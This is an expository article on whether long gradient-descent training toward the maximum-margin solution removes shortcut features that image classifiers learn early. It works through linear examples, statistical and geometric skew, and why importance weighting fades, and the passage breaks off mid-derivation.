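# Does training longer toward the maximum margin remove shortcut features that a network learned early?

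## Shortcuts, margins and what training does after the errors are gone

Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network to classify images, changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. The network can learn any regularity in the training images that helps lower the loss, and some regularities hold only because of how the images were collected. Researchers call these shortcuts, or spurious features, and networks often learn them early. It is less clear what happens to them when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

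Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 photographs to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 950 of them the background matches the bird, as when a duck is on a pond or a woodpecker is on a tree. In the other 50 it doesn't, as when a duck is crossing a meadow or a crow is walking along a beach. The background is a *shortcut feature*, an input feature that agrees with the label on most training examples but may not do so on new data. The bird's shape is a *stable feature* (also called a core, invariant or signal feature), whose relation to the label holds both in training and outside it. The 950 photographs where the shortcut agrees with the label form the *majority group*, and the other 50 form the *minority group*. The minority share q is the fraction of training examples in the minority group, here 0.05. If q = 0, the shortcut agrees with every training label, so the labels can't distinguish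 a classifier that uses the bird's shape from one that uses the background.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the similar case of white swans and bears, where colour alone sorts nearly every picture but fails on polar bears. Most experiments add the shortcut artificially. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses handwritten digits in two colours. 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 are green, so q = 0.1. Colour dominates the variation between these images, and networks learn it early. One reason to use artificial data is that the field has lacked a general and rigorous definition of a "feature", as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and researchers can more easily say what the features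 are in a dataset they assembled themselves.

### How hard each example pulls on the weights

Write the label as y = +1 or −1 and the network's output as f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. A common choice of loss for two classes is the logistic loss,

loss(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

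whose slope is −1/(1 + e^m). One step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights by a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes the direction that would raise its own margin, multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), and this factor is the force with which the example pulls. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. An example that the network already classifies well contributes next to nothing.

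In the bird photographs all margins start near zero, so every picture pulls with a force of about one half, for a total of 475 from the majority and 25 from the minority. Any weight on the background therefore moves quickly in the majority's direction. Suppose this continues until the background alone produces a margin of 4 on the majority and −4 on the minority. The 950 majority pictures now pull with a total force of about 17, and the 50 minority pictures with about 49. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) explains late improvement by this reversal: once the shortcut saturates, the examples that agree with it give less signal, and the minority's share of the gradient grows enough, in capable models, to overcome the preference for the simple feature. The network may respond to the minority's pull by learning the shape of the bird or by memorizing, which means fitting the 50 pictures one by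 one through their individual noise. The arithmetic doesn't determine which. When q = 0, there are no minority pictures, and all the forces shrink together.

In such a case, the stable feature undergoes *gradient starvation*, which means that the feature the network learns first makes the loss small, and other predictive features then receive little gradient. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a dataset. Their network then classified altered test pictures perfectly, but its accuracy on unaltered ones was 43.2%, worse than chance.

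*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient training to find simple functions of the input first, and often to stick with them. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows.

Starvation is about competition for gradient, while simplicity bias is about which functions training finds first. They usually occur together, because the simple feature tends to be learned early and use up the gradient, but either can occur without the other. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived starvation in a model with two features of the same simple kind, one present in every example of a class and the other only in some. The rarer feature is still learned poorly. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that untrained networks with random weights favour simple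 functions because of their activation functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds an experiment on images made of two tiles, an easy digit and a harder object. Changing only the activation function shifted the network's preference from one tile to the other, although with enough iterations the model came to rely mainly on the simple features.

Neither idea establishes what longer training does. The formal theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation by the network's response to a feature at the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that it does not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features when the better fit to the data outweighs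 the extra description length of a more complicated rule. But that prediction is about the number of training examples. Predicting the effect of more passes over the same 1,000 photographs requires knowing where gradient descent goes once no training errors remain.

### Where a linear classifier ends up

A classifier with one weight per input feature and output w·x reaches the late phase of training when every training example has a positive margin. The loss is then small, but no finite weights can make it zero. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so the weights keep growing. Dividing each margin by the length of w gives the normalized margin, which removes the effect of this growth and makes other changes easier to see. The *maximum-margin solution* is the classifier whose smallest normalized margin over the training set is as large as possible.

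Gradient descent moves toward this solution because an example's force, 1/(1 + e^m), is almost exactly e^(−m) when its margin m is large. The ratio between two examples' forces therefore grows exponentially with the difference between their margins. If two examples have normalized margins of 1 and 1.5, the one with the smaller margin pulls about 7 times as hard when w has length 4 and about 22,000 times as hard when w has length 20. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins (the support vectors) move the weights, and w turns toward a weighted sum of them.

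Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this into a theorem. If some linear classifier separates the training data, and gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss with a small enough fixed step, then after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. That vector points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptional ones. The logarithm comes from a balance: if the tightest margins grow like log t, their force is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to log t.

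For a linear classifier, then, early learning does not affect the direction the weights converge to. The theorem guarantees convergence to ŵ from any starting weights, including ones that use only the background. Whether the shortcut goes away depends on whether ŵ puts weight on it, which varies with the geometry of the training set.

Under the theorem, convergence to the maximum-margin direction is slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. A classifier trained for a thousand steps would need about a million in total to halve its remaining error, and about a trillion to halve it again. A shortcut that the maximum-margin solution ignores could still dominate the output at any point where someone would plausibly stop training.

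Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). The theorem does not cover such a network, but the weights grew and the loss shrank roughly as it would suggest. Validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% at epoch 400, when the training error was still 0.07%. It was 8.92% at epoch 2,000, with no training errors left, and 8.9% at epoch 4,000. They take this as support for continuing to train after the training errors are gone. That support looks weak, since nearly all the improvement came while the network still made training errors. Validation error on ordinary images also doesn't show whether the network relies on shortcuts.

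The result applies to plain gradient descent and close variants, such as gradient descent with momentum. In a small example from the paper, training with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, had not reached ŵ after two million epochs. A fixed amount of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also changes the limit.

### Networks with hidden layers

The known result for deeper networks is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^k for some fixed k. A fully connected k-layer network with ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero) has this property if it has no bias terms. For homogeneous networks, the normalized margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^k.

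Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that once the loss has dropped below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases again. The smoothing replaces the smallest margin by a quantity computed from the total loss, and the difference vanishes as the weights grow. (For ReLU networks the proof concerns gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.) They also showed what the weights approach. Consider the problem of finding the shortest θ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions:

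θ = Σₙ λₙ ∇mₙ(θ), with every λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 wherever mₙ(θ) > 1.

The weights are a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the directions that would raise the smallest margins among the training examples. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the weights converge to a single direction. Their proof doesn't cover networks with bias terms or skip connections, which are common in practice, but in their experiments the margins of a DenseNet, which has both, also stabilized.

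For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions are enough to identify the best solution. They are not enough for a network, because its margins depend on the weights in a non-convex way. A KKT point is then like a point where a function's slope is zero, which may be a maximum, a minimum or neither. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that gradient flow reaches the global optimum in fully connected networks without nonlinear units. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum, so some small change in the direction of the weights would enlarge the margin. The paper gives a training set on which this happens with positive probability from a random start.

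In the linear case, the data alone determine the final direction. In a network, what it learned early may help determine which KKT point it approaches, so a hidden layer built around the background could stay that way however long training lasts. The theorems allow this but don't show that it happens. Shah and colleagues found networks that keep a straight boundary where a bent one has a larger margin, which suggests that the concern is real.

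*Gradient Starvation* points out that a maximum-margin classifier in a deep network's hidden space can pass very close to the training images themselves, so a large margin relative to the weights does not guarantee a large distance in the space of images. The margin grows slowly in deep networks too. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Lyu and Li measured a normalized margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, so the length of training describes a run poorly unless the step size is also known.

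### What would count as removing the shortcut

The weights as a whole keep growing late in training, so reliance on a shortcut should be measured relative to other features. Suppose the weight on the background, which is the shortcut, goes from 2 to 4 while the weight on the bird's shape goes from 1 to 8. The shortcut's weight has doubled, but it has gone from twice the shape's weight to half of it. With further training, relative reliance on the shortcut can fall (*displacement*), stay the same (*persistence*) or rise (*strengthening*). Displacement can be partial, since the ratio can settle above zero.

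Margin growth alone does not show which of these outcomes occurred, because the margin can increase when the network relies more on the bird or when it relies more on the background and memorizes the exceptions. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, treats a normalized margin that keeps increasing after the training error reaches zero as the observable sign that the maximum-margin idea holds, and this is a reasonable test of that idea.

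The most direct measure of reliance is the ratio of the two features' contributions to the output. In a linear classifier, each contribution can be calculated exactly as the feature's weight times its value. A network's output does not divide so neatly, so Shah and colleagues instead replace one feature with a value drawn at random, regardless of the label, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task drops to 50%, the network was relying on that feature alone. If accuracy and outputs stay the same, the network was ignoring it.

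Another measure is accuracy on new minority examples. In the late phase, accuracy on the training minority is 100% by definition, even if the network only memorized those examples. *Gradient Starvation* describes a network that classified hair colour on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training data. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on the worst group. Minority accuracy is easy to obtain, but it can be low either because the shortcut is strong or because the stable feature is hard to detect.

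A third instrument is the probe, a new linear classifier trained to predict the background from the activations of the frozen network's last hidden layer. If the probe predicts the background accurately, the network still represents it, whether or not the output depends on it.

Probes and output measures can disagree because the output of a typical network is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, f(x) = v·h(x). The activations h(x) may encode both the background and the bird's shape, and the weights v determine how much each affects the output. Training can change v to reduce the background's effect without changing h. This lowers the network's *reliance* on the background, which is a property of f, but leaves its *representation* of the background in h intact.

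*Gradient Starvation* contains an experiment that comes close to showing this, again with coloured digits. It compares a network trained in the ordinary way with one trained with a penalty on the size of its outputs. The test images reversed the relation between colour and label. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. On images with both colour and digit, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%, because the digit's shape outweighed the colour in the penalised network. The experiment does not completely separate learning the colour from using it, since colour still determined the penalised network's output when there was no digit. The settings were also chosen with access to the test data. But minority accuracy alone would have suggested that the penalty had removed the colour. A bird classifier in the same condition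 would classify the crow on the beach correctly, but the background feature would still be available to anyone who later refitted its last layer on new photographs.

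## A linear classifier whose maximum margin ignores the shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use a training set with two input features and only four distinct points, which is small enough to follow a shortcut's weight exactly from the start of training to the limit. The set is an abstract version of photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The stable feature equals the label y. The shortcut equals By for a share 1 − q of the examples (the majority group) and −By for the remaining share q (the minority group), where the positive number B sets the size of the shortcut relative to the stable feature.

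The task is deliberately easy, since a linear boundary on the stable feature alone separates the classes and the shortcut adds no information. Most earlier explanations of shortcut learning assumed that the stable feature was noisy or harder to learn, and neither is true here. If a trained classifier still relies on the shortcut, the cause must be how gradient descent reaches its solution.

### The maximum margin

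Let the classifier be f = w·(stable feature) + v·(shortcut), and let a = Bv be the shortcut's contribution to the output. Every majority example then has margin w + a, and every minority example has margin w − a. The smallest normalized margin is

(w − |a|) / √(w² + v²).

Moving v away from zero in either direction lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the maximum-margin solution has v = 0 and ignores the shortcut.

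The maximum-margin solution does not depend on the minority share q, as long as q > 0. One cow on sand among a million photographs rules out the shortcut just as half a million would. At q = 0, the minority constraint disappears and the maximum-margin weights jump to a multiple of (1, B), so the shortcut contributes B² times as much to the output as the stable feature.

The convergence theorem for linear classifiers therefore guarantees that a/w goes to zero for any q above zero, but how it gets there depends strongly on q.

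### How the shortcut's weight changes

Take gradient descent with very small steps on the average logistic loss, starting from zero weights, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. Then

dw/dt = (1 − q)/(1 + e^(w+a)) + q/(1 + e^(w−a)),

da/dt = B² · [(1 − q)/(1 + e^(w+a)) − q/(1 + e^(w−a))].

The two fractions are the total pulls of the majority and the minority. Both groups pull w up, but they pull a in opposite directions. When B is large, a moves much faster than w, so it quickly settles where the two pulls cancel. With q = 0.1 there are nine majority examples for each minority example, so the pulls cancel when each minority example pulls nine times as hard as each majority example.

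At the start w is close to zero, so the margins are a for the majority and −a for the minority, and the classifier gets every minority example wrong. The ratio of the two forces is e^a, so a rises toward ln((1 − q)/q), which is ln 9, or about 2.2. As w grows, both margins become large and positive, and the forces approach e^(−(w+a)) and e^(−(w−a)). Their ratio becomes e^(2a), so the groups balance at half the earlier value of a, and a falls to ½ ln((1 − q)/q), about 1.1.

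The classifier gets the minority examples right once w exceeds a. For q = 0.1 this happens at about t = 10, when both equal 1.42. Most of the fall in a therefore occurs while the classifier is still making training errors, and afterwards a falls only from 1.42 to 1.10. Meanwhile w keeps growing: with a at its final value, dw/dt is about 2√(q(1 − q))·e^(−w), or 0.6e^(−w), so w ≈ ln(0.6t).

| t | Stable contribution w | Shortcut contribution a | a/w |
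|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 10³ | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 10⁶ | 13.3 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 10⁹ | 20.2 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Longer training shrinks the shortcut's weight, a, relative to the stable weight, but only by making the stable weight larger. Nothing pushes a toward zero. If a were reset to zero late in training, the majority examples would contribute a larger gradient than the minority examples, and a would rise back to 1.1.

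A refinement of the theorem by Soudry and colleagues gives the same constant. If the support vectors span the data, as the four points do, then for almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) converges to a fixed vector. At this limit, each support vector pulls on the classifier in proportion to its coefficient in the maximum-margin solution. Here the two groups' coefficients must have equal sums for their shortcut components to cancel.

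The early peak depends on the loss and on B. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), which Nagarajan and colleagues use for most of their theory, the ratio of forces is e^(2a) throughout, so a never exceeds its final value. With B = 1 they solve this case exactly:

w + a = ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t), w − a = ln(1 + 2qt).

The second equation gives the minority's margin, which takes a time of order 1/q to become appreciable. With the logistic loss and B = 1, the peak is only about 1.14 for q = 0.1. In all of these cases, a ends at ½ ln((1 − q)/q).

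Nagarajan and colleagues also trained the classifier numerically on 2,048 examples, with B = 1, the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.001. The shortcut's share of the weight vector seemed to level off, at a higher level for stronger correlations, although in theory it should go to zero. It seemed to level off because the decline is slow, as the table shows, and at that learning rate even reaching t = 10³ takes a million steps.

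### Which test examples still go wrong

Once w exceeds a, the model classifies all four points correctly, so it would score 100% on a test set in which every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. Minority accuracy therefore jumps from 0% to 100% just after t = 10, when the shortcut still contributes almost as much to the output as the stable feature.

Errors return when the shortcut takes values beyond those in training. An example whose shortcut is −cBy has margin w − ca, so the classifier gets it wrong if c is larger than w/a. Longer training raises this threshold, from about 5.8 at t = 10³ to 12 at t = 10⁶ and 18 at t = 10⁹. However long training lasts, though, the classifier will still label a cow as a camel if the sand behind it is vivid enough. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict the shortcut to two values during training but not in testing, so that they can test both a reversed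 correlation and a larger shortcut.

Weakening the stable feature has the same effect as strengthening the shortcut. If a cow is partly hidden and its stable feature is a tenth of its usual size, the margin at t = 10³ is 0.64 − 1.10 = −0.46, and the prediction is wrong even with an ordinary background. The strength of the stable feature varies across real images, so a shortcut that is harmless on the four points may still cause errors when the correlation reverses.

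### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of failure *statistical skew*: the majority outnumbers the minority, and gradient descent absorbs the imbalance early and loses it slowly. They distinguish it from geometric skew, in which the maximum-margin solution itself uses the shortcut. Their theorem on statistical skew covers stable features with any number of dimensions, provided that these features have the same distribution in the majority and minority of the training set. For the exponential loss and large t, it bounds the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable contribution, up to constant factors, between

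ln[(2 − q)/(1 + √(q(1 − q)))] / ln t and ln[(1 − q)/q] / ln t.

The upper bound holds because, as in the four-point case, a cannot exceed ½ ln((1 − q)/q) and the stable contribution grows like ln t. The lower bound is more informative. The general theory already allowed convergence as slow as 1/log t, but it only bounds the error from above, so a particular shortcut could still disappear faster. The lower bound rules this out for every such dataset with q below 0.5. The full version replaces some of the constants with quantities that depend on the data. At q = 0.5 both bounds are zero because there is no correlation to learn.

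To find the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric skew. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and made two copies of each. They added an image channel, either all on or all off, that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. This gave a control set of 60,000 images in which the channel and the label were uncorrelated. They then duplicated the images whose channel agreed with the label until there were ten times as many of them as of the others, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates do not change where the training points lie, so the margins a classifier can achieve stay the same.

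A fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable to changes in the extra channel than one trained on the control set. A ResNet, a standard image network, gave the same result on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines added as the shortcut. In that experiment, the control set had 50,000 images, and the skewed set had 455,000 built from only 5,000 originals.

The comparison isolates the effect of repetition well because both networks saw the same distinct images. It provides weaker evidence about training duration, because the default runs lasted 50 epochs for the digits and 200 for the photographs. The experiments show that the imbalance matters at ordinary training lengths, but they do not follow its effect much further. The linear theory also does not fully explain the photograph results. Even the network trained on the balanced control set lost some accuracy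 when the lines changed, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how networks learn representations.

They did follow a linear classifier for longer, on a dataset about obesity. They resampled the data so that using public transport became correlated with the label, and duplicated majority examples until they made up 75% or 85% of the 500 examples. They trained for 10,000 epochs, far more than the classifier needed to reach zero training error. Over that time, public transport's share of the total weight fell very slowly toward its final value near zero, and more slowly with the 85% majority.

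### Why reweighting the minority fades

An obvious remedy for statistical skew is to make each minority example count r times, either by repeating it or by multiplying its loss. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend oversampling of this kind when the groups are known. In the four-point dataset, a then settles at

½ ln[(1 − q)/(rq)].

For q = 0.1, a weight of r = 3 halves the final value of a to 0.55. With r = 9, the groups balance from the first step and a stays at zero. With r = 81, a settles at −1.1, so the classifier uses the shortcut with the opposite sign. But in every case w grows like log t, and the direction of the weights converges to the same maximum-margin solution.

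The reason is that multiplying a force e^(−m) by r has the same effect as lowering the margin m by ln r. Even a weight of 256 is equivalent to lowering the margin by only 5.5, which is decisive when margins are around 2 but negligible when they are around 100.

Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found similar behaviour in neural networks. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a chosen factor, usually to correct for a difference between the training data and the data of interest. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number no longer clearly followed the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently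 weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which probably makes agreement easier, but it still suggests that the class weights had little lasting effect.

The effect of importance weights faded slowly. In the original study, models with extreme weights needed over 100 epochs to stabilize when BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when the weights still have much of their intended effect. The finding that importance weights fade therefore applies to very long training and may never matter in ordinary practice. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller replication, also found a large early effect that later dissipated.

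Several of Byrd and Lipton's variations fit the explanation by margins. A penalty on the network's squared weights preserved some of the effect of weighting examples, presumably because it keeps margins from growing until ln r is negligible. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and does not limit the network's weights this way, preserved none. Removing examples from one class changed the final predictions, while reducing their weight did not, since removal can change which points determine the margin. A ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, fits the explanation less well because it still responded to the example weights after 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton found large outputs there too, and did not identify the mechanism.

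They weighted classes, however, and a shortcut divides each class into a majority and a minority. Later proofs cover both cases because they apply to weights on individual examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that bounded weights don't change the limit direction of a linear classifier on separable data. In their bound, the distance from that direction still shrinks like 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor. That constant is smallest when the weights match the training examples' coefficients in the maximum-margin solution. In the four-point dataset, those coefficients sum to one half for each group, so the constant is smallest at r = 9, the same weight that keeps a at zero.

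*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to example weights that change during training. Its main example is group DRO, which repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. With the squared loss, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the linear model's parameters, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss ends at the same solution. The paper proves a similar result for very wide networks, provided the example weights converge to positive values. Penalizing the size of the parameters did not help unless the penalty was strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

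All this holds only if the classifier can fit every training example. Otherwise, errors on one group trade off against errors on the other, and the loss weights still matter at the end of training. Xu and colleagues prove this for the inseparable part of a dataset. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit every example.

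Where the effect of loss weights does fade with training, they help by changing when the network learns each distinction between classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, which uses the squared loss, weighting makes the network learn all distinctions at about the same rate but doesn't change the solution it eventually reaches.

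Changing the loss can make the effect of importance weights permanent. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) uses a loss whose tail falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. A weight then multiplies the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect persists as margins grow. In experiments on imbalanced CIFAR-10 and a subset of CelebA, importance weighting gave significantly better test accuracy with this loss than with cross-entropy.

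But the same property stops long training from diluting the shortcut. Suppose the forces in the four-point dataset fall like 1/m². For q = 0.1 and large B, the forces then balance when the majority's margin is three times the minority's, so a stays at half of w however long training continues. To dilute the shortcut with a power-law loss, the user has to know which examples belong to the minority and weight the groups correctly, whereas long training with the logistic loss dilutes it without that knowledge.

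The effect of importance weights fades during training with the logistic loss. This does no harm for the four points, because unweighted training also approaches a solution that ignores the shortcut. Under geometric skew, the classifier would start using the shortcut again as the effect of the weights faded.

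## A linear classifier whose maximum margin uses the shortcut

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) in effect adds many noise features to each example in the four-point dataset. These features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and carry no information about the label. In photographs of cows and camels, they would be incidental details such as the shapes of the clouds. The stable feature still equals y, and the shortcut still equals By on the majority and −By on the minority. The stable feature alone still separates the classes perfectly, but the maximum-margin solution may now use the shortcut.

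Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples, with B = 10, q = 0.1 and 300 features in total. They tested it on data where the shortcut instead disagreed with the label in about 90% of examples. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The classifier got about 90% of new majority examples right, but only about 30% of new minority examples. It had fitted the roughly 100 minority training examples using their noise, which does not recur in new examples.

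### What each solution costs

The maximum-margin solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so it uses the shortcut if doing so makes the vector shorter. Suppose there are n training examples, k of them in the minority, and d noise features. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its weight vector has squared length 1.

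Now let the shortcut contribute u to the majority's margin and the stable feature 1 − u. Majority examples still have a margin of 1. Minority examples get (1 − u) − u = 1 − 2u, which is 2u too little, and the noise has to supply the rest. An example's noise vector δ has a squared length of about d, and two independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal when d is large. Adding (2u/d)·yδ to the weights therefore raises that example's margin by 2u and hardly affects the others. Doing this for all k minority examples costs k·(2u/d)²·d = 4u²k/d in squared length. The shortcut itself is cheap, since a feature of size B needs a weight of only u/B to contribute u. The total is

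‖w‖² = (1 − u)² + (u/B)² + 4u²k/d.

This is smallest at u = 1/(1 + c), where c = 1/B² + 4k/d. The shortcut contributes more than the stable feature whenever c is below 1.

For B = 10, k = 100 and d = 10,000, c is 0.05 and u is about 0.95. The weight vector's squared length is 0.048, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the stable feature, so the normalized margin is about 4.6 times as large. Every minority example in the training set has a margin of 1. New minority examples, whose noise the classifier has not memorized, have margins of about −0.90, give or take 0.19, so the classifier misclassifies practically all of them.

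The term 1/B² comes from using the shortcut, and 4k/d comes from memorizing the exceptions. The second term is small when the minority is small and there is plenty of noise to tell its members apart. Without noise, memorization is impossible and the maximum-margin classifier doesn't use the shortcut, as in the four-point dataset. When B = 1, c is above 1 however much noise there is, so the shortcut can't outweigh the stable feature.

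Longer training reduces relative reliance on the shortcut in this example, but not by enough to matter. After the first step of gradient descent from zero weights, the shortcut contributes B²(1 − 2q) = 80 times as much as the stable feature. The direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, where the shortcut still contributes 1/c = 20 times as much, so further training does not lower the ratio to zero.

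This calculation is approximate because it ignores the cross-talk between noise vectors, which are not exactly orthogonal. Cancelling the cross-talk exactly increases the squared norm that memorization adds to the weights from 4u²k/d to about 4u²k/(d − n), but u is still about 0.95 when d is 10,000 and n is 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the classifier uses the noise only to fit the minority. If it uses the noise to fit the majority as well, the weights become slightly shorter and the ratio falls from 20 to about 17.

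### The 300-feature run and the theorem

The sketch does not cover the run that Puli and colleagues report. With 298 noise features and about 100 minority examples, 4k/d is 1.3, which gives u ≈ 0.43, so the stable feature should outweigh the shortcut. A thousand noise vectors also can't be nearly orthogonal in 298 dimensions, and because they overlap, memorization requires an even larger weight norm. Yet the trained classifier relied mainly on the shortcut.

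One possible reason is that the run had not reached the maximum-margin solution. Under plain gradient descent the loss falls like 1/t, so with a step size of 1 it would take on the order of a billion steps to reach 10⁻⁹. Even 1,000 updates per epoch would give only 50 million over the whole run. The paper does not name the optimizer for this experiment, but an adaptive one such as Adam seems more likely, and adaptive optimizers can approach a different solution from the one gradient descent approaches. The run shows that a shortcut can persist through very long training, but it is weak evidence about the maximum margin.

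In another run with 200 features, the classifier still used the shortcut to some extent but reached 100% accuracy on the reversed test data. This change is consistent with the earlier comparison, since memorization requires larger weights when there are fewer noise features. Puli and colleagues use this run to argue that a non-zero weight on the shortcut does not by itself imply errors. Errors on the minority depend on whether the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature.

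Their main theorem gives conditions under which the maximum-margin solution does rely more on the shortcut. Let w be the weight on the stable feature and v the weight on the shortcut. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for every n above N₀ and every k between 0 and n/10, if

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

then Bv > w with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set. The margin of a new minority example is then a normally distributed quantity with a negative mean, so accuracy on the minority is at most 50%.

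The proof makes the same comparison as the sketch but also bounds the cross-talk between noise vectors. It derives a lower bound on the length of any solution that relies at least as much on the stable feature as on the shortcut, then constructs a shorter solution from the shortcut and the minority examples' noise vectors. Each minority example gains a margin proportional to d from its own noise vector, while the interference from the other minority examples' noise vectors is proportional to only √(kd). When d is large enough relative to k, the classifier can memorize the whole minority without disrupting its predictions on the majority.

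A corollary extends the result to classifiers that are not *overparameterized*, meaning they have fewer weights than training examples. It applies when d = τn for some τ below 1, as long as k is below both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)). Researchers had often attributed shortcut learning to overparameterization. Few people would question ordinary logistic regression when examples outnumber weights and one feature predicts the label perfectly.

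However, the constants in Puli and colleagues' proof are very large. C₁ is about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority, the theorem requires about 4.5 billion features. The corollary, which does not require overparameterization, is proved only for minorities of less than about one in 100 million, so the training set must contain roughly 110 million examples before it can include even one from the minority. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, and the effect probably appears under much less extreme conditions.

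Penalizing the length of the weights does not solve the problem, because the classifier uses the shortcut to keep the weights short. Puli and colleagues tried weight decay on a version of the task with 800 features. A penalty of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties made accuracy worse than with no penalty. They suggest that when the weights must be short, the classifier reduces its loss more per unit of length by using a feature of size 10 than by using one of size 1.

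### Other versions of the cost comparison

Nagarajan and colleagues make a similar comparison without separate noise features to define *geometric skew*, which they distinguish from statistical skew. Here the incidental details are part of the stable feature, which has many dimensions. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on those dimensions that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest one that does so for the minority alone. A classifier that ignores the shortcut needs w_all, while one that uses the shortcut for the majority needs something like w_min to fit the exceptions. Geometric skew is the gap between the lengths of w_all and w_min.

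For a shortcut of size B = 1, they prove that the maximum-margin weight v on the shortcut satisfies

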